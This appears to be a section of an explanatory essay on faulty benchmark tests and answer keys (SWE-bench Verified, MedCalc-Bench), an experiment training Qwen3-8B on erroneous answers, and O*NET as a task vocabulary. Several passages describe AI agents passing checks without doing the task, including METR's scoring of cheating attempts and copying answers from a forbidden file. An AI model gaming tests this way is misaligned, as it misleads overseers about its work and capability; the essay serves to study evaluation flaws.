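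### Tests and answer keys

Executable tests avoid disagreements between graders because a program gives the same result each time, but that result can still be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, has 500 problems from real software projects. The agent gets a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code, and a program then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen.

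OpenAI audited 138 of these problems in February 2026 and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. It had chosen problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be faulty. Software developers had screened the whole set for unfair tests before OpenAI released it in 2024.

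A test can reject correct work by requiring something the description leaves out. Suppose a user files a bug report asking for an error message when someone enters a negative price. The original programmer wrote "Price must be positive", and the test requires those exact words. An agent that writes "Negative prices are not allowed" has fixed the bug but fails the test. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, so they might pass by reproducing the original wording.

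Newer tests have not solved this. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, are broken.

Errors are also common in tasks with a single numerical answer. In MedCalc-Bench, models calculate medical scores, such as a patient's risk of bleeding, from a written case. GPT-4 extracted the facts from each case and hand-written scripts calculated the reference answer, so not all of the benchmark's errors were made by people.

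Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro review each of the 1,047 test answers five times. At least four of the five reviews found a likely error in 279 answers (26.6%). They then had the model calculate every answer from scratch without seeing the original, which put the share of likely errors at 27.3% or more.

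The errors came from different stages of the work:

| Source of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Extracting facts | GPT-4 apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin, giving a physically impossible value |
| The script | It counted part of a coma score twice |
| The question | It asked for a correction for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was low |

Both checks used the same model, so they could share its mistakes. Physicians therefore calculated the answers to 50 of the cases where the new and original answers differed most. They agreed with the new answer in 37 cases and with the original in 10. The original answers are much more accurate overall than in this sample, which was drawn from the most disputed cases.

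Because of the errors, four leading models scored 16 to 23 percentage points lower against the original answers than against the corrected ones.

### Training on a faulty specification

The researchers also tested the effect of using such answers as rewards. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, with reinforcement learning on the same 4,593 problems. They rewarded one copy for matching the original answers and the other for matching the recalculated ones.

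| Test | Before training | Trained on original answers | Trained on recalculated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cases calculated by physicians | 28% | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 cases with recalculated answers | Not given | 62.6% | 71.4% |

The physicians' cases are a fairer test than the larger set, because Gemini produced most of the larger set's answers as well as the recalculated training answers. But they exaggerate the typical effect, because the researchers chose cases with large disagreements. On three related sets of medical questions, the advantage was only about one percentage point. Even so, the faulty answers clearly limited what the model learned, while still improving it.

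That model didn't have to look for gaps, because matching a wrong answer earned the full reward. A more capable agent may also find ways to pass a test without doing the task. Suppose that a check wrongly accepts 1% of the bad solutions an agent might try. A single bad solution will probably fail, but if the agent tries 200 independent ones, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

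Training would then reinforce the one that passed.

If a test rejects good work, an agent gets less credit than it deserves and may learn to guess what the test's author wanted. If tests accept bad work, an agent can learn to produce it for full marks. OpenAI's figure for SWE-bench Verified covers tests that reject correct solutions, so it doesn't show how often the tests accept incorrect ones.

Cheating can also make an agent's ability very hard to measure. METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, estimates the length of task that an agent can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating. METR did not consider the estimates robust.

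Choosing between those figures requires a further specification of what counts as cheating. An agent that copies the answer from a file it was told not to open is clearly cheating. But a programmer who reads a project's tests to find out what the software should do is often doing the job well, and whoever writes the rule has to decide when an agent that does the same has gone too far.

### Is there a shared vocabulary of tasks?

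No vocabulary of tasks is as widely shared and precisely defined as SNOMED CT is for medicine, so BEHAVIOR-1K had to take its activities from three surveys of how people spend their time and from the titles of more than 180,000 WikiHow articles. HealthBench's physicians wrote most of their criteria for individual conversations, and coding tests are specific to individual programs.

The nearest equivalent is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It lists roughly 19,000 tasks across about 900 occupations and links them to more general work activities, so a researcher can find similar tasks in different jobs. Like SNOMED CT and GO, it has public funding and permanent staff.

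O*NET's staff update it mainly by surveying workers, or experts on the occupation when workers are hard to reach. Workers rate how important each task is and how often they do it, and can suggest missing tasks. This is a good way to find out what a job involves, but the staff update only some of the occupations each year, so a task can become common before it appears in the list.

AI researchers use O*NET widely. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) used its tasks to estimate which jobs language models could affect. Anthropic has matched conversations with its Claude models to O*NET tasks to study how people use the models at work. Both uses need only a broad description of each task, because neither involves checking whether a particular piece of work is correct.

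Much more is missing when an agent has to do the task. O*NET lists opening, sorting and distributing incoming correspondence, including email, as a task for executive secretaries. This is close to tidying an inbox, but the entry doesn't specify which messages are urgent, who may see them, or whether the secretary may delete any. A new secretary would learn these things from the person she works for, and they would change if she moved to another office.

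OpenAI's GDPval, a 2025 evaluation of AI on professional work, shows how much an evaluator has to add to O*NET. OpenAI used O*NET to help choose 44 occupations, but experienced professionals then wrote 1,320 detailed tasks based on their own work. Other professionals in the same occupations compared the AI's results with human work without knowing which was which.
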